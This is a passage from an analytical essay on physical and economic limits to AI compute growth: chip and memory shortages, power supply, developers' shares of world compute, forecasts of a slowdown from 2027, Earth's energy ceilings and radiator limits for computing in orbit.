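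High-bandwidth memory is scarce because every accelerator needs stacks of it and only a few companies make it. In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI identified this memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins it to the processor, as the main constraints on the output of AI chips. In October 2025 SK Hynix, a leading maker of such memory, said customers had already bought all of its output for 2026. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, another sign that demand exceeded supply. The shortage raises prices and delays deliveries, but it doesn't permanently limit cluster size because manufacturers can build more factories.

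Power plants are also slow to build. Large ones in the US have taken two to six years, longer than the data centers they would supply. Existing plants have little power to spare because their owners have already sold much of the output under long contracts. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that it would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

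A developer can pay for new power plants, however. Epoch AI estimated that the infrastructure to power a cluster's GPUs would cost about 40 percent as much as the GPUs by 2030, and that the US could expand its power supply with gas or solar within three to five years of deciding to do so. Six gigawatts is only 0.5 percent of the country's 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, but it is difficult to deliver that much power to one place by a certain date.

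Residents can also stop a project, usually over noise, water or electricity bills. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of US data center projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. A company can often move a blocked project to another county, so opposition mostly causes delay. It would limit clusters more if many regions with spare power refused projects at once. Local opposition is also another reason to spread a training run over several smaller sites.

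### The world's compute and the share of one run

The total number of AI chips in the world is a poor guide to how many can work on one task. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the world had 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with less than 2 percent of them at the largest site. It now estimates that companies had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. It has also raised its estimate for New Carlisle, the largest site at the time.

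The next table compares these totals with the compute of OpenAI, which had the most of five leading developers according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last row shows the H100 cluster that could repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days.

| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|
| World, sold | 20 million | – |
| World, running | 16 million | 100% |
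| OpenAI, all uses | 1.7 million | 11% |
| OpenAI, research and training | About 0.9 million | 5% |
| New Carlisle | 0.47 million | 3% |
| Run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days | 0.15 million | 1% |

Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, especially for DeepMind, whose figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five had less than 40 percent of the compute that was running. The rest served other AI developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and cloud customers.

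Epoch AI has not published a world total for late 2026, but its data allow a rough estimate. The 99 sites have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest have roughly 800 to 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that density all 99 would hold 13 to 19 million. In September, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute. If that share still applies, the world now has about 30 to 40 million H100-equivalents in operation, and Colossus 2 has 4 to 5 percent of them.

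Training runs can grow for a while without any increase in chip production, because a single run uses only part of the existing stock of chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned clusters between 2019 and 2025 had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. A developer could therefore make its runs about ten times larger by using a whole cluster for one run, but it could do this only once, and at the recent growth rate the increase would be used up in less than a year and a half.

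The same applies to a developer's share of the world's chips. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and keep growing fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. They would have 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, they could not grow faster than chip production.

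### Whether growth will slow from 2027

The main argument that compute growth will slow is financial. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. At that rate a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he did not expect anyone to pay unless AI had become far more capable. Once spending stopped rising, computing power would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

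A reader replied that this was too pessimistic, because chip factories would keep expanding and chips would keep improving. He estimated that production would grow 1.3-fold a year and hardware would improve 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Competition could also cut chip companies' profit margins. Nesov answered that this could lower the price of a system by at most about 60 percent, a one-time gain that would save less than three years. The two estimates are much closer to each other than to the present growth rate.

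Longer building times are another reason to expect compute growth to slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer to find out.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Typical delay |
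|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Rent GPUs | None |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

By this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay, which would postpone the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. So far investors have not waited, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is three times as much as in 2025, while the estimate was based on its compute growing 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms. Companies can also shorten the delays by building faster, as xAI did when it built the first part of Colossus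 in 122 days, or by applying for permits before they have the money to build.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also expects a slowdown, but for a different reason. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in how much AI systems improve through scaling, not in how much hardware companies can build. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, because six tenfold increases multiply compute by a million and leave about half of the loss.

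A millionfold increase takes less than nine years at fivefold annual growth and 41 years at 1.4-fold growth. Ord adds that reinforcement learning started from a small base and could grow perhaps tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and tenfold again after that, so he expected little slowing in 2026. His argument concerns the value of compute rather than its supply, and would hold even if power and chips were unlimited. But the two are connected, because companies will stop paying for larger clusters if the models improve too little.

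People who expect growth to continue point to how much AI companies already earn. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI argues that more compute leads to better models, which attract customers whose payments buy more compute. It forecasts internally that it will have at least 10 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. In 2024, Epoch AI expected one company to gather 8 gigawatts for a training run in 2030. OpenAI's total capacity will pass 8 gigawatts if its forecast is right, although it also needs much of that capacity to serve customers.

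The *Compute Forecast* that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario projected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027. The 2025 figure was close, and the rough estimate of 30 to 40 million running in late 2026 also fits the forecast. It also projected that spending on AI data centers would reach $1 trillion in 2027, but actual spending nearly reached that level in 2026. Forecasts of rapid growth have therefore done well so far, but this one stops at the end of 2027, and the disagreement is about growth after that.

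Supporters of both views mostly agree on the figures for the next year or so, because the sites are already under construction. They disagree about whether revenue will grow fast enough afterwards. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, more than 6 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Otherwise, compute would keep growing, but much more slowly, probably from some time between 2027 and 2030.

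### The energy available on Earth

Over a longer period, companies can build more factories and power plants, so the limit becomes how much energy is available. Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold. They also estimated that solar power on Earth could raise the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could multiply the energy used by AI chips by about 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

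AI has already used part of this room. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's data have a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, and typically draw 60 to 80 percent of it. If these sites represent 44 percent of the world's AI compute, all AI compute draws roughly 30 gigawatts, about 1 percent of the world's electricity. AI's share can therefore rise 10- to 30-fold instead of 100-fold, which lowers the total to roughly 60,000.

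The factor of 3,000 for solar power is also extreme. The world uses about 20 terawatts (20,000 gigawatts) of power, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Even perfect panels would have to cover more than half of the Earth's surface to collect it. Panels that covered 1 percent of the surface and converted a fifth of the light into electricity would supply about 190 terawatts on average, which is still more than 6,000 times what AI uses now.

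More efficient chips would add to this, up to the limits on energy per operation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that efficiency could improve by a factor of about 100 with conventional technology and by a factor of several million at Landauer's limit. Collecting all of the Sun's light with machines in space would increase the energy supply by another factor of a billion.

| Ceiling for all AI computing | Multiple of late 2026 | Years at threefold growth | Years at 1.4-fold growth |
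|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on 1% of the Earth, today's chips | 6 × 10³ | 8 | 26 |
| Earth-based solar limit, today's chips | 6 × 10⁴ | 10 | 33 |
| The same, chips 100 times as efficient | 6 × 10⁶ | 14 | 46 |
| All sunlight, chips 100 times as efficient | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 33 | 108 |
| All sunlight, chips at Landauer's limit | 2 × 10²⁰ | 43 | 139 |

At threefold growth, computing could reach the last of these ceilings within the lifetime of a child born today. This mostly shows that threefold growth can't last. Long before a company ran out of sunlight, it would need more factories, panels and workers than the economy could provide at that pace. The ceilings also ignore reversible computing, which could get more work out of the same energy.

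### Computing in orbit

A satellite in a suitable orbit has sunlight almost all the time and needs neither a grid connection nor the consent of neighbours. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to launch two test satellites with TPUs by early 2027. But a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only as infrared radiation. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off

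heat = 2εσAT⁴

where A is the area of the panel, T is its absolute temperature, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴) and ε is the emissivity, about 0.9 for a good radiator.

| Radiator temperature | Heat per square metre of panel | Panel area per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 750 watts | 1.3 km² |
| 45 °C | 1,040 watts | 0.96 km² |
| 80 °C | 1,580 watts | 0.63 km² |

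A gigawatt of computing in space needs almost a square kilometre of radiator at 45 °C, the temperature of the liquid that enters a Rubin rack. In a low orbit, heat from the Earth raises this to about 1.1 km², even if the panels stay edge-on to the Sun. The main cooling system of the International Space Station can remove about 70 kilowatts, or 1/14,000 of a gigawatt. If the panels and their coolant weigh 5 kilograms per square metre, which is optimistic, the radiators for one gigawatt would weigh 5,500 tonnes, 13 times as much as the whole station.

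A hotter radiator could be much smaller, because the heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The chips can't run much hotter, so the satellite would need a heat pump. An ideal pump that raised the radiator from 45 to 127 °C would reduce its area by half, or about 0.5 km², but would increase the satellite's electricity use by 26 percent. At 25 percent efficiency, solar panels for one gigawatt already cover about 3 km², and the pump would require another 0.8 km² of panels, making the satellite larger overall.

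The radiator area an orbital cluster needs grows in proportion to its power, so radiators don't set a sharp limit on its size. But they add weight, which makes the price of computing in orbit depend on the price of a launch, and they force the machines farther apart. A 10-gigawatt cluster with its panels and radiators side by side would cover about 40 km², and light would take 21 microseconds to cross it. That is too slow for splitting individual matrices across the whole structure but fast enough for data parallelism.

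At the scale of the last two ceilings in the table on energy, the machines would be too far apart to work as one cluster in the present sense. Collectors around the Sun at the Earth's distance would be up to about 1,000 light-seconds apart. In a 100-day training run, machines on opposite sides could exchange gradients at most about 8,600 times, compared with the 1.8 million steps in Epoch AI's scenario for 23 sites. The machines could run an enormous number of separate copies of a model, but a single synchronous training run could not use most of their computing power.
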